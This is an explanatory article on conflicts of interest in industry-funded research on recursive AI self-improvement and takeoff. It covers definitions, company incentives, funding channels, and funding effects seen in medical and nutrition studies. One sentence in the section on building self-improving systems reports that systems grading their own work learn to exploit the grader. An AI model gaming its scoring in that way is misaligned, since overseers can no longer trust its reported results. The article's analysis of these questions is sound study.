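# Conflicts of interest in company-funded research on self-improving AI and takeoff

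## What does it mean for research on self-improving AI to have a conflict of interest?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more. The idea goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that a sufficiently capable machine could help to design a more capable successor. Several AI companies now pursue RSI openly. They also fund, host or supply the data for much of the research on how far it has gone and where it will lead, so much of what the public knows about RSI comes from organisations that stand to gain or lose from the findings.

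### Self-improvement and takeoff

RSI can take forms other than the popular picture of a program rewriting its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through a whole research organisation of people, AI agents, automated tests and computers. The loop is recursive if the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for gains in the next. A company whose AI writes most of its software does not necessarily meet that condition, because faster coding may leave the slowest parts of research as slow as before.

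Companies use the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) in a weak and a strict sense. In the weak sense, AI speeds up progress by assisting its developers. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a policy blueprint dated 2 June 2026, uses RSI this way and reports "early signs" of it in today's systems. In the strict sense, an AI system designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published two days later, uses this definition and says "We are not there yet." Because the definitions differ, both statements could be true of the same company at the same time.

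An Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, found the same range of definitions among the leading companies in September 2026. Some count any AI contribution to improving a model as self-improvement, while others count only a fully autonomous process. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the reporters that self-improvement in the broader sense has been going on for years, since developers use one generation of models to write code for the next. Earlier that month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) had distinguished "progress toward RSI" from "full RSI" and said that people still set the company's research priorities. A headline saying that self-improvement has begun, or is still years off, therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition the speaker is using.

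Takeoff is the period in which AI moves from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Researchers describe it by its speed and shape. *AI Takeoff*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety researchers, contrasts a "soft" takeoff lasting years or decades with a much quicker "hard" one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three speeds in his book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide, summarizes them: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one lasts months or years, and a fast one could be over within minutes or days.

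How fast a takeoff could go depends partly on what AI can improve. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research non-profit Forethought, describes separate feedback loops in software, chip design and chip production. In a software intelligence explosion, better algorithms alone would drive the takeoff, with no additional computing hardware. Forethought expects AI to automate the software loop first. That loop also has the shortest delays, since training a new model takes less time than building a chip factory. It would probably be the hardest to notice from outside as well, because better algorithms don't require any construction.

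RSI does not have to lead to takeoff. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), notes that repeated self-improvement often levels off, and that even fully automated research would need time, energy and money for its experiments.

### Measuring, modelling and building

Research on RSI covers three activities, and each needs a different sort of evidence.

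One is measuring how much AI currently speeds up AI work. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that companies track how researchers spend their time, how computing power is divided between uses, and how much of the research budget goes on capital, among other things. Outsiders can also try to measure the speed-up, but it is difficult. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, studies software developers who do some of their tasks with AI and some without. By February 2026, between 30% and 50% of the developers it surveyed were keeping some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. AI is likely to help most on those tasks, so METR concluded that its estimate of the speed-up was probably too low. Companies can measure from the inside, and they publish some figures. Anthropic, for example, has said that its model Claude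 leads 26% of the company's model research and development, according to the Los Angeles Times.

Researchers modelling future takeoff instead write down assumptions about how research effort turns into progress, then work out what would follow. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), for example, weighs AI's help with research against the rising difficulty of further discoveries, allows for the delay before a discovery comes into use, and examines when the process would begin to amplify itself. The answer is conditional on the model's assumptions.

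Other researchers try to build self-improving systems. Ordinary research agents improve something like the efficiency of a training run without changing the process that finds the improvements. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), the aim is to improve that process. Such systems depend heavily on how their work is scored, because systems that grade their own work learn to exploit the grader. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that self-training works where a computer can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, and gets worse where it cannot.

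Each activity requires different personal judgments. Someone measuring a speed-up decides which tasks to include, a modeller picks values for quantities nobody has observed, and a builder chooses the score that defines success. A funder's interest can influence any of these choices without anyone falsifying a number.

### What makes something a conflict of interest

The standard account of conflicts of interest comes from medicine. *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), by the political philosopher Dennis Thompson in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, defines a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which professional judgment about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest". Spevick's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* (2003) quotes the definition in full. *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education,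 and Practice* (2009), by an expert committee of the US Institute of Medicine, keeps Thompson's structure but says that the circumstances create a *risk* of undue influence. This small change is useful because "tends to be unduly influenced" can sound like an accusation that influence has already occurred.

The primary interest is what a profession owes the people who rely on it. For a doctor, that includes the patient's welfare. For someone studying recursive self-improvement, it is an accurate account of how AI is affecting the pace of AI research, including how uncertain that account is.

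Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends or colleagues. Most are legitimate, but they become objectionable when they outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision. The National Academies chapter *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* explains that policies focus on money because it is easier to identify and count, not because it corrupts more than ambition does. In AI research, the financial interest may be a salary, company shares, a grant or in-kind support, such as free use of a model or early access to an unreleased one, which a researcher may need for the next paper.

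A conflict of interest is a situation that exists "whether or not a particular individual or institution is actually influenced", in the words of the National Academies chapter. For example, everyone who wrote *From AGI to ASI* did the work at Google DeepMind, which has a large stake in how governments and investors see the future of AI. By the standard definition, they all had a conflict of interest. That doesn't determine whether their list of obstacles to takeoff is a good one, which readers can judge only by examining the list.

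People accused of a conflict often answer that money would never sway them. That may be true, but outsiders cannot read motives, and seriously investigating them would be intrusive and slow. A better objection is that critics should judge the work and ignore its funding. The National Academies chapter replies that many people who depend on a finding cannot judge it, and that those who can may do so only after the damage is done. This reply is weaker when a study's data and code are public, because any competent critic can then check the result, and strongest when the data never leave the company.

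Conflicts also differ in severity, which the Institute of Medicine committee judges by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it would do. The likelihood rises with the value of the secondary interest, the length and depth of the relationship, and the researcher's freedom to make important decisions. By that standard, someone paid a modest one-off fee to run a fixed test has a mild conflict, while an employee with shares who chooses the test, the sample and the headline figure has a much more serious one.

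### A conflict is not a wrong result

Suppose a company pays an outside team to find out whether its coding agent speeds up AI research, and will later decide whether the team may test its next model. Researchers complete 40 similar tasks. The 20 tasks done without the agent take 6 hours each. Of the 20 done with it, 15 take 3 hours each, and 5 in which the agent makes serious mistakes take 9 hours each. The average with the agent is (15 × 3 + 5 × 9) ÷ 20 = 4.5 hours, so the speed-up is 6 ÷ 4.5, or about 1.3. The team leader then decides that the 5 slow runs were set-up failures and removes them. The average drops to 3 hours and the reported speed-up rises to 2.

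The conflict of interest began when the team signed the contract, before anyone had timed a task. The team would have had the same conflict if it had reported 1.3.

Whether the published figure of 2 is wrong depends on why the five runs failed. If a network fault peculiar to that week caused the failures, 2 is the better estimate and the conflicted team got it right. If agents also fail this way in ordinary use, 2 is too high. The leader may have excluded the runs in good faith, finding a set-up failure easier to believe because a high number was welcome. That is bias, an inclination toward one result, which people may not notice in themselves. If the leader had known the failures were typical and concealed them, it would be fraud. A team with no ties to any company could also report 2 by mistyping a formula, which would be an error without any conflict of interest.

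Of these, bias deserves the most attention. The Online Ethics Center's *Conflicts of Interest*, a teaching resource on research ethics, describes how bias can enter through the design of an experiment, the collection of data, the choice of statistics or the presentation of results. The Center adds that bias can be a more serious threat than deliberate misconduct, because the people affected do not know that their behaviour has changed. The usual defences against fraud would not help in the example above, because every number in the data file is genuine.

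### Why the problem is sharp here

Medicine has had research with conflicts of interest for decades, and it has some ways to correct the results. Other groups can run their own trials of an approved drug, and doctors can see whether patients get better. Research on RSI has far fewer ways to correct its results.

A handful of companies hold much of the evidence. Anthropic observes that public benchmarks show what a model can do, but not how much it speeds up the development of the next one. Outsiders need internal data to judge that, and the data they get can be limited. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very low risk from automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for the models, so the company relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff. Sometimes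 the public sees no data. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that he strongly expects the current speed of progress could be sustained into RSI, "based on internal results". He may well be right, but readers cannot see those results to evaluate them. Companies can have good reasons for secrecy, and Chan and colleagues accept that commercial sensitivity may justify showing some measurements only to auditors or governments, but the public would still lack that information.

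The findings also inform decisions about regulation and investment that involve a great deal of money. OpenAI has asked the US Congress for mandatory safety rules that include shared measures of progress towards RSI. Companies have also written such measures into their own rules. The second version of OpenAI's safety framework counted a fivefold acceleration of progress, sustained for several months, as one sign that a model had reached the "Critical" level. The forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI itself would certify whether it had crossed that line. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic, then worth almost $1 trillion, published its account of self-improvement while preparing to sell shares to the public. *When AI starts writing itself* (2025), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, observes that such valuations depend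 on investors believing that a company has a technical edge. The same speed-up figure can therefore raise a company's valuation and bring it closer to a rule that would slow it down.

Finally, nobody has seen a takeoff. Among the routes to far more capable AI that Genewein and colleagues examine, only the growth of computing power, models and data has a historical record to forecast from. They call the dynamics of recursive improvement poorly understood. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* points out that present measurements capture parts of the feedback loop but do not show how a better AI researcher changes the productivity of later AI development. When two takeoff models disagree, researchers have no earlier case to check them against, so a modeller whose assumptions happen to suit a funder may go uncorrected for years. Governments and investors will have to act on the forecasts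 in the meantime.

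## Which companies pay for this research, and which findings would serve them?

AI developers, chip makers and venture investors pay for research on self-improving AI through several channels, including formal grants to outside researchers.

### How the support reaches researchers

Much of the best-known evidence comes from companies' own staff. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic's own research group, the Anthropic Institute, used previously unreported company data. Fortune highlighted its findings that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. One of the two authors, Jack Clark, is a co-founder of Anthropic. A month earlier, he had put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Clark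 is unusually well placed to make that forecast, but he also has an unusually large stake in it, because he and the other co-founders together control the company.

In-house researchers also have far more resources than outsiders. By April 2026, the Claude usage of Anthropic's own staff, valued at customer prices, exceeded the company's monthly spending on employees, excluding pay in shares. Anthropic disclosed this in its prospectus, as Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reported.

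Investors pay for a different part of the research by backing start-ups. Recursive Superintelligence, which aims to build AI that improves itself, raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion. GV, the venture capital arm of Google's parent company Alphabet, led the round with the investment firm Greycroft, and the chip makers Nvidia and AMD took part, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. GV summed up the start-up's thesis as "AI is code, and now AI can code," from which the investors reasoned that the self-improvement loop can close. At the time, Recursive had published no concrete technical results. Its founders will be testing a hypothesis that their own company's value depends on.

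Recursive is one of many such ventures. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) cites a count by The Economist of 29 new AI laboratories that had raised $23 billion in two years. Fewer than 35% of them had released a commercial product, and just over half had published any code. Not all of them work on RSI. One of the most prominent, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia.

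Companies also commission work from outside organisations. Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, lists its company contracts and collaborations on its *Funders* page. They include work for OpenAI on the FrontierMath benchmark, model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI, and a small pilot of a new benchmark for Anthropic in 2024. Epoch also wrote a joint report with Google DeepMind and tested the company's "AI co-mathematician". Most of Epoch's money comes from grants and donations. When Epoch considers a partner, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything publishable. It aims to charge at least as much as an industry consultant would, so that it does not subsidise the partner. The page gives amounts for most donations but not for the company contracts, and Epoch may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000.

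Much of the evidence in arguments about takeoff comes from benchmarks. Researchers combine many of them into a capabilities index, a single score, and check whether its growth is accelerating. A company that pays for a new benchmark therefore helps decide what counts as progress, even if it never sees a draft of the paper that uses the score.

Some companies also give grants. Anthropic (2026) has announced $10 million for Canadian AI research, and it has committed $200 million to working with governments to study AI's effects on economies and societies, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Both purposes are broad, and neither commitment is documented as funding research on takeoff.

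Companies also give in-kind support. NDTV reported that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations. But AI companies have given it model access and tokens, the units in which they measure and sell model use. METR uses these for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations.

There is little evidence of company grants for outside research on takeoff itself. None of the company contracts on Epoch AI's list has "takeoff" or "self-improvement" in its title, but that is one organisation's list, and other researchers may hold unpublicised grants. On the present evidence, in-house work and access to company models matter more than grants. A researcher who loses access to a company's unreleased models cannot get it from anyone else, while one who loses a grant can look for another donor.

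### What a finding of fast self-improvement would do for a company

Evidence of fast self-improvement can help a company raise money. Business Standard reported that Anthropic, in its prospectus, described a feedback loop in which each version of Claude helps build the next, and told investors it believed this was "further strengthening our leadership position". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets "closing the loop" as the company's core business plan, and thinks Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

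Findings that warn of fast progress may also attract staff who want to work on the danger, and may later drive them away, although the evidence is anecdotal. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic as a researcher in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, according to The State of AI, a website about the industry. He resigned in September and told WIRED that many in the field see the next year or two as "crunch time for humanity", as Singh recounts.

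Fast self-improvement also strengthens the case for strict rules, which can favour large companies because some of the cost is the same for everyone. If a law required every developer to spend $100 million a year on outside evaluators, secure facilities and paperwork, the bill would be about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, which was $33.24 billion according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Recursive would have to spend 15% of its $650 million funding round each year. Lawmakers could avoid this effect by exempting small developers. A rule that suits large companies may still be a good rule, so the advantage is only a reason to look harder at a company's evidence for the rule.

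The same finding can also damage a company. Anthropic warned investors that if its models advance too quickly for its safety measures, the result could be accidents, government intervention and harm to its reputation, and that an accident at any leading AI company could set off a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses", according to KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing national security concerns that it did not define, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Anthropic's report on self-improvement came out the same month, though nobody has shown that one led to the other. Still, a company that tells officials its technology is accelerating has to consider the risk of such orders.

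A company's own safety rules may be the most direct way a finding can work against it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as models improve, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress attributable to AI. In November 2026 the company told investors that it could reach this threshold imminently, according to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026). It based this on internal estimates and its expectations for future models, not on current ones. It also admitted that its data on the pace of development arrive late, so it might not recognise a sharp acceleration until afterwards. Anthropic was considering changes to the policy at the time, with the stated aim of keeping people in charge, which shows that a company can change its own threshold as it approaches it.

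### What a finding of slow progress would do

Slow progress would be worst for companies that sell AI and little else. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Freely downloadable models trailed the best commercial ones by only about four months. If Claude stopped improving, customers would soon have cheaper models of similar quality.

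Anthropic has also made spending commitments that only make sense if it keeps growing. The Tech Portal reports about $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion. Four quarters at that level would bring in $67.8 billion, slightly less than the payments due, and the company would still have salaries to pay. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could survive a year without growth, but not many such years on these terms.

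Saini and Wang's *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* describes a worldwide fall in share prices in October as investors began to doubt that spending on data centres would pay off quickly enough. A credible study showing that AI gives little help with AI research would have added to those doubts.

A company could also benefit from a study that finds AI self-improvement will be slow. It could cite the study to oppose new regulation, or as evidence that its next model falls below the company's safety thresholds and can be released on schedule. A developer that had fallen behind could use it to persuade investors that the leader would not soon get much further ahead. Google and Meta would have less to fear from slow progress than Anthropic would, because they have large advertising businesses.

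### Chip makers and companies that own parts of each other

Chip makers do best if AI progress is fast and needs ever more chips. They therefore have an interest in an argument usually made for slow takeoff, that AI research is limited by the computing power available for experiments. If that is right, takeoff will be slower, because chip factories take years to build, and every AI company should buy as many chips as it can get. It is less clear whether a software intelligence explosion would benefit chip makers, because better algorithms might let customers manage with fewer chips or might make each chip so productive that customers want more.

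Companies' stakes in one another also affect which findings would serve them. When Anthropic sold shares to the public, it also sold $26 billion of them privately to AMD, Broadcom, Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft, according to The Tech Portal. Alphabet has the most complicated interests of the six. It owns Google DeepMind, which publishes its own research on takeoff, and its venture arm backs Recursive. Google also held a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, while supplying Anthropic with computing power and reselling its models. A Google DeepMind researcher who cast doubt on Anthropic's claims of self-improvement might seem to be disparaging a competitor, but Anthropic is also one of Google's largest investments.

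The table lists how the main findings would affect different kinds of company. The entries are inferences from the companies' business positions and do not record how any company has behaved.

| Finding | Leading AI developer | RSI start-up | Chip maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is sharply accelerating AI research | Helps with investors and recruits; may bring regulation or cross the company's own thresholds | Supports the idea that investors paid for; may bring regulation | Suggests growing demand |
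| AI helps a great deal, but people remain in charge | Helps with investors and reassures regulators | Leaves the main goal unproven but plausible | Suggests growing demand |
| Progress is slow or levelling off | Hurts the valuation; weakens the case for regulation | Threatens the company's reason to exist | Hurts if customers cut their orders |
| Computing power limits progress | Favours developers that already have the most chips | Hurts, unless the start-up can afford more chips | Helps directly |
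| Better software alone could drive takeoff | Favours whoever has the best algorithms; raises alarm | Helps, since a small team could compete | Could go either way |

The second row suits a leading developer best, because the company can tell investors that its models are making it much faster and tell regulators that people still make the important decisions. Both claims may be true, but in-house findings that support both deserve especially careful reading.

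### Anthropic's call for a slowdown

Anthropic is a good test case because it called for a slowdown while preparing to sell shares. It announced on 1 June 2026 that it had filed a confidential draft of its prospectus. Three days later it published *When AI builds itself* and, as Fortune reported, urged an industry-wide pause. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for AI developers to improve their models more slowly, according to NDTV. Saini and Wang write that Anthropic then released a new model, Opus 5.5, to keep up with OpenAI. Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October.

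Anthropic has since gone public at $83 a share, above the range of $70 to $78 that it had set eight days earlier, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The company raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). According to The Tech Portal, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, while the co-founders may have to wait up to a year. People who work on Anthropic's studies of self-improvement may therefore have a personal stake in the share price well into 2027.

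A company about to sell shares arguably would not call for slower progress unless it meant it. Anthropic's legal structure gives this some support. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' profits against the public benefit. A trust whose members are meant to have no financial stake can elect most of the board, and the co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Outside shareholders would therefore find it hard to stop the company from giving up some profit for safety.

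Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. thezvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if others do too. Yeni Şafak reported that the company told investors its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" without similar limits. An industry-wide slowdown would remove that disadvantage and might preserve the lead of whichever company was ahead when it began. Amodei may have been sincere, and the proposal may be wise, but it was not clearly against Anthropic's interest.

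The State of AI argues that Anthropic's prospectus deserves more trust than the company's earlier warnings. Talk of existential risk used to have little downside for Anthropic and set it apart from its competitors, whereas a company is legally liable for what it tells potential investors. The argument is good for factual claims, such as how much code Claude writes, but weaker for the list of risks, because a company is more likely to be sued for omitting a risk than for including one. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, pointed out that long lists are normal in such documents, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic's list was still unusually long, filling 93 of 335 pages, or 28%, compared with about 15% for SpaceX, by KSAT's page counts.

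It is also unclear whether the warnings cost Anthropic any money. Investors paid more than the planned price after the company told them that dramatic acceleration could be imminent. They might have paid even more without the warning, or the warning might have excited them, and the share price is consistent with either.

Anthropic's choice of figures shows more clearly how a company can have an interest in both emphasising and playing down rapid progress. In its prospectus, Anthropic reported that its engineers were each contributing more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. According to NDTV, METR studied the company's internal data, estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and judged that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration. The figures do not contradict each other, because code volume and model improvement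 are different quantities. Still, the larger figure appeared in a document for investors, and the understatement in a document about safety. One would expect this if each audience's concerns had influenced what Anthropic emphasised, but two documents are far too few to establish that they did.

### Whether the direction of bias can be presumed

A reader who knows that a large developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI paid for a study can't tell from that alone whether to adjust the study's speed-up figure up or down. A critic who suspects bias should say who was going to use the figure, what decision depended on it and which answer would have suited the company at the time. It is more reasonable to presume the direction of bias when the funder is an RSI start-up with no other business, because nearly all of its value depends on one answer.

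A statement against interest deserves extra weight because people rarely invent claims that hurt them. The amount of extra weight depends on how likely the company would be to make the statement if it were false. For example, a reader might think there is a 50% chance that AI has doubled the pace of a company's research, and the company then announces that it has. The probabilities below are hypothetical.

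| Effect of the announcement on the company | Chance of announcing it if true | Chance of announcing it if false | Reader's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purely helpful | 80% | 60% | 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6) = 57% |
| Partly helpful, partly harmful | 60% | 30% | 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.3) = 67% |
| Purely harmful | 40% | 10% | 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.1) = 80% |

Of the three announcements, a company is least likely to make the one that harms it, but that one changes the reader's view most. Few real announcements belong in that row, because the harm is often easier to see than the benefit that comes with it. Saini and Wang reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cited AI safety in September when he said the company would not sell shares to the public in 2026. That looks like a real sacrifice, but according to Yeni Şafak, OpenAI also planned to wait and see how the market received Anthropic. OpenAI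 could have had both motives.

Most of Anthropic's warnings about self-improvement belong in the middle row, but one of its less noticed statements fits better in the bottom row. According to Infobae, the company told investors that it did not expect to be able to let Claude build successive generations of frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight or understanding, even if this became technically possible. That puts a limit on the feedback loop it was asking them to finance, although it would also reassure a regulator. Stronger evidence would come from a company that slowed its own work while its rivals carried on, since it would lose sales whether or not anyone believed its reasons.

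## Does industry funding change what studies find?

In medicine, company-funded studies favour the company's product more often than other studies do. This statistical association between who pays for a study and what it concludes is called a funding effect. Researchers have also found funding effects in studies of tobacco and sugary drinks. Nobody appears to have measured one in research on self-improving AI or takeoff, so the evidence has to come from other fields, counts of company ties in AI, and one set of interviews.

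### Drug trials

Analysts usually test for a funding effect by gathering the clinical trials in some area of medicine, dividing them by source of funding and comparing the outcomes, as *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains. Medicine suits this method because most trial reports name their funders, and trials in the same area are often similar enough to pool.

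In 2017 Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Their review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, was for Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence. Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). At these ratios, if 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 company-funded studies would report favourable results and 67 would draw favourable conclusions.

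In their Cochrane review, Lundh and colleagues found little sign of sloppy methods in company-funded trials. These trials were about as good as others at assigning patients to treatments at random, keeping track of them and reporting all the planned outcomes. They were better at blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who is receiving which treatment. The reviewers concluded that the standard tools for assessing bias could not explain the gap. A funded study can therefore pass an ordinary quality check and still belong to a body of research that leans towards the funder. Company-funded studies did differ from others in that their conclusions agreed with their results less often.

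The review says that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable findings, but a comparison of this kind can't establish that sponsorship is the cause. Companies may mostly fund trials of drugs they have good reason to believe in, and those drugs would do well whoever tested them. Companies may also test their drugs against weak competitors.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials that tested the same pairs of psychiatric drugs but had different funders. For example, Wyeth, the maker of the antidepressant Effexor, was the only funder of 14 trials that compared it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor was more effective in 12 of those trials, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

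In trials sponsored by the maker of paroxetine, another antidepressant, 47% of patients responded to the drug and 31% to a placebo, a lead of 16 percentage points. In the other trials, 25% responded to paroxetine and 23% to a placebo, a lead of 2 points. The funding effect for paroxetine against placebo is the difference between the two leads, 14 points. Across 509 published trials, Oostrom found that a drug looked 49% more effective against the same competitor when its maker was involved than when its maker was not.

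Oostrom also found that companies test more effective drugs and compare them with weaker competitors, so simpler comparisons mix several effects. Most of the remaining gap came from publication bias. Trials in which the sponsor's drug did well were more likely to be published, and the gap shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. A funding effect can therefore arise even if every published trial is honest and accurate. The trials may still have differed in ways the data did not record, but they were similar in length, dosage and the patients they enrolled.

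*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92% of trials with only industry funding favoured the sponsor, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. The first percentage is 1.15 times the second. Readers can easily mistake the published odds ratio of 2.9 for almost three times the chance of a favourable result, because odds ratios are much larger than ratios of percentages when an outcome is common.

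### Tobacco, soft drinks and some exceptions

The largest gaps between industry-funded and independent findings come from tobacco and nutrition, often from studies of review articles. Reviews on the same question can draw on many of the same experiments, so when they disagree, it is often because their authors included different experiments or interpreted them differently. Barnes and Bero's classic 1998 study of reviews on passive smoking found that authors with ties to the tobacco industry were far more likely to conclude that it was harmless. The pattern seems to have continued with newer products. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* cites a 2019 analysis of 94 publications on e-cigarettes, in which 95.1% of studies without financial conflicts found potential harm, compared with 7.7% of tobacco-funded ones.

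In *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias* (2013), Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues examined 17 systematic reviews of whether sugary drinks cause weight gain. One review reached different conclusions for adults and children, so there were 18 conclusions. Two researchers classified them without knowing who had funded the reviews, and agreed 93% of the time. Authors with ties to food companies reported no clear link with weight gain in five of their six conclusions (83%), while other authors did so in two of 12 (17%). The first percentage is five times the second, but with so few reviews the confidence interval for that ratio runs from 1.29 to 19.34.

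A gap like this does not show which side is right. Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues acknowledge that the independent researchers could have been biased instead, through prejudice or by not publishing studies that found no effect. They think this is less likely, partly because the largest and best trials in children also found that sugary drinks lead to weight gain.

Small samples can make funding effects look far more precise than they are. Among reviews of artificially sweetened drinks, 18 of 22 by authors with food-industry conflicts reached favourable conclusions, compared with one of nine by other authors, a ratio of 7.4. These figures come from *Correction* (Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero, 2020). The original article had misprinted "1/9" as "4/9", which would have made the ratio only 1.8. Because three reviews can change the ratio that much, the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than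 its size.

Small samples can also hide an effect. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* found no significant link between funding and conclusions in 67 trials of additives to infant formula. Yet 32 of the 40 industry-funded trials were positive, compared with 7 of the 11 with other declared funding. The ratio of those proportions is 1.26, not far below Cochrane's, but 11 trials are too few to distinguish it from chance.

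Company-funded studies can also report smaller benefits than independent ones. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found this pattern in animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol. One possible reason is that a company deciding whether to pay for human trials would lose money by believing inflated results. If so, the figures an AI company uses to plan its own research may be more reliable than those it prepares for investors.

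We can't infer anyone's motives from these comparisons. A company can produce a funding effect without pressuring anyone, by supporting scientists whose methods already tend to give the answers it likes.

### Company ties in AI research

AI researchers have started to count company ties, but not to test how those ties affect findings. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, collected 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. They identified company affiliations by searching for company names and abbreviations such as "Ltd" and "GmbH". About 28% of the papers had at least one author affiliated with a company. That share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018 but was more than a third in 2024. Most papers with a company author were collaborations with authors from outside companies, and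 company authors alone wrote only 2.7% of all the papers.

Bosten and Kleinberg treat every such affiliation as a conflict of interest, but they sensibly do not infer that it does harm, since they did not compare the papers' conclusions. Their method misses academics who receive company grants or free use of a model, and it includes company employees whose employer may have no stake in the particular result.

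Estimates of how many papers have industry ties vary widely with what researchers count as a tie. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) counted only the funding that authors acknowledge and found that large technology companies funded about 10% of papers at ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) included recent grants, jobs and collaborations, and found ties to four technology companies in 49% of 295 papers. Neither study can show that funding affects conclusions, because Gnewuch and Ruas analysed citations and Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared topics.

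### Company and academic views of self-improvement

The closest evidence on recursive self-improvement itself comes from interviews. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

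The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes. They covered how AI would speed up AI research, what milestones would signal a sharp acceleration, and whether companies would release systems capable of it or keep them for internal use. Interviewees also said whether they expected an "intelligence explosion", in which recursive self-improvement (RSI) sustains itself without people. Other questions were about risks, regulation and how often colleagues discussed the subject.

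The company researchers and academics agreed more than one might expect. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement. They differed more on how hard this would be, with most company researchers seeing a fairly clear path through gradual improvements and academics more often expecting major obstacles, such as the difficulty of producing truly original ideas. There were exceptions, including a professor who saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work.

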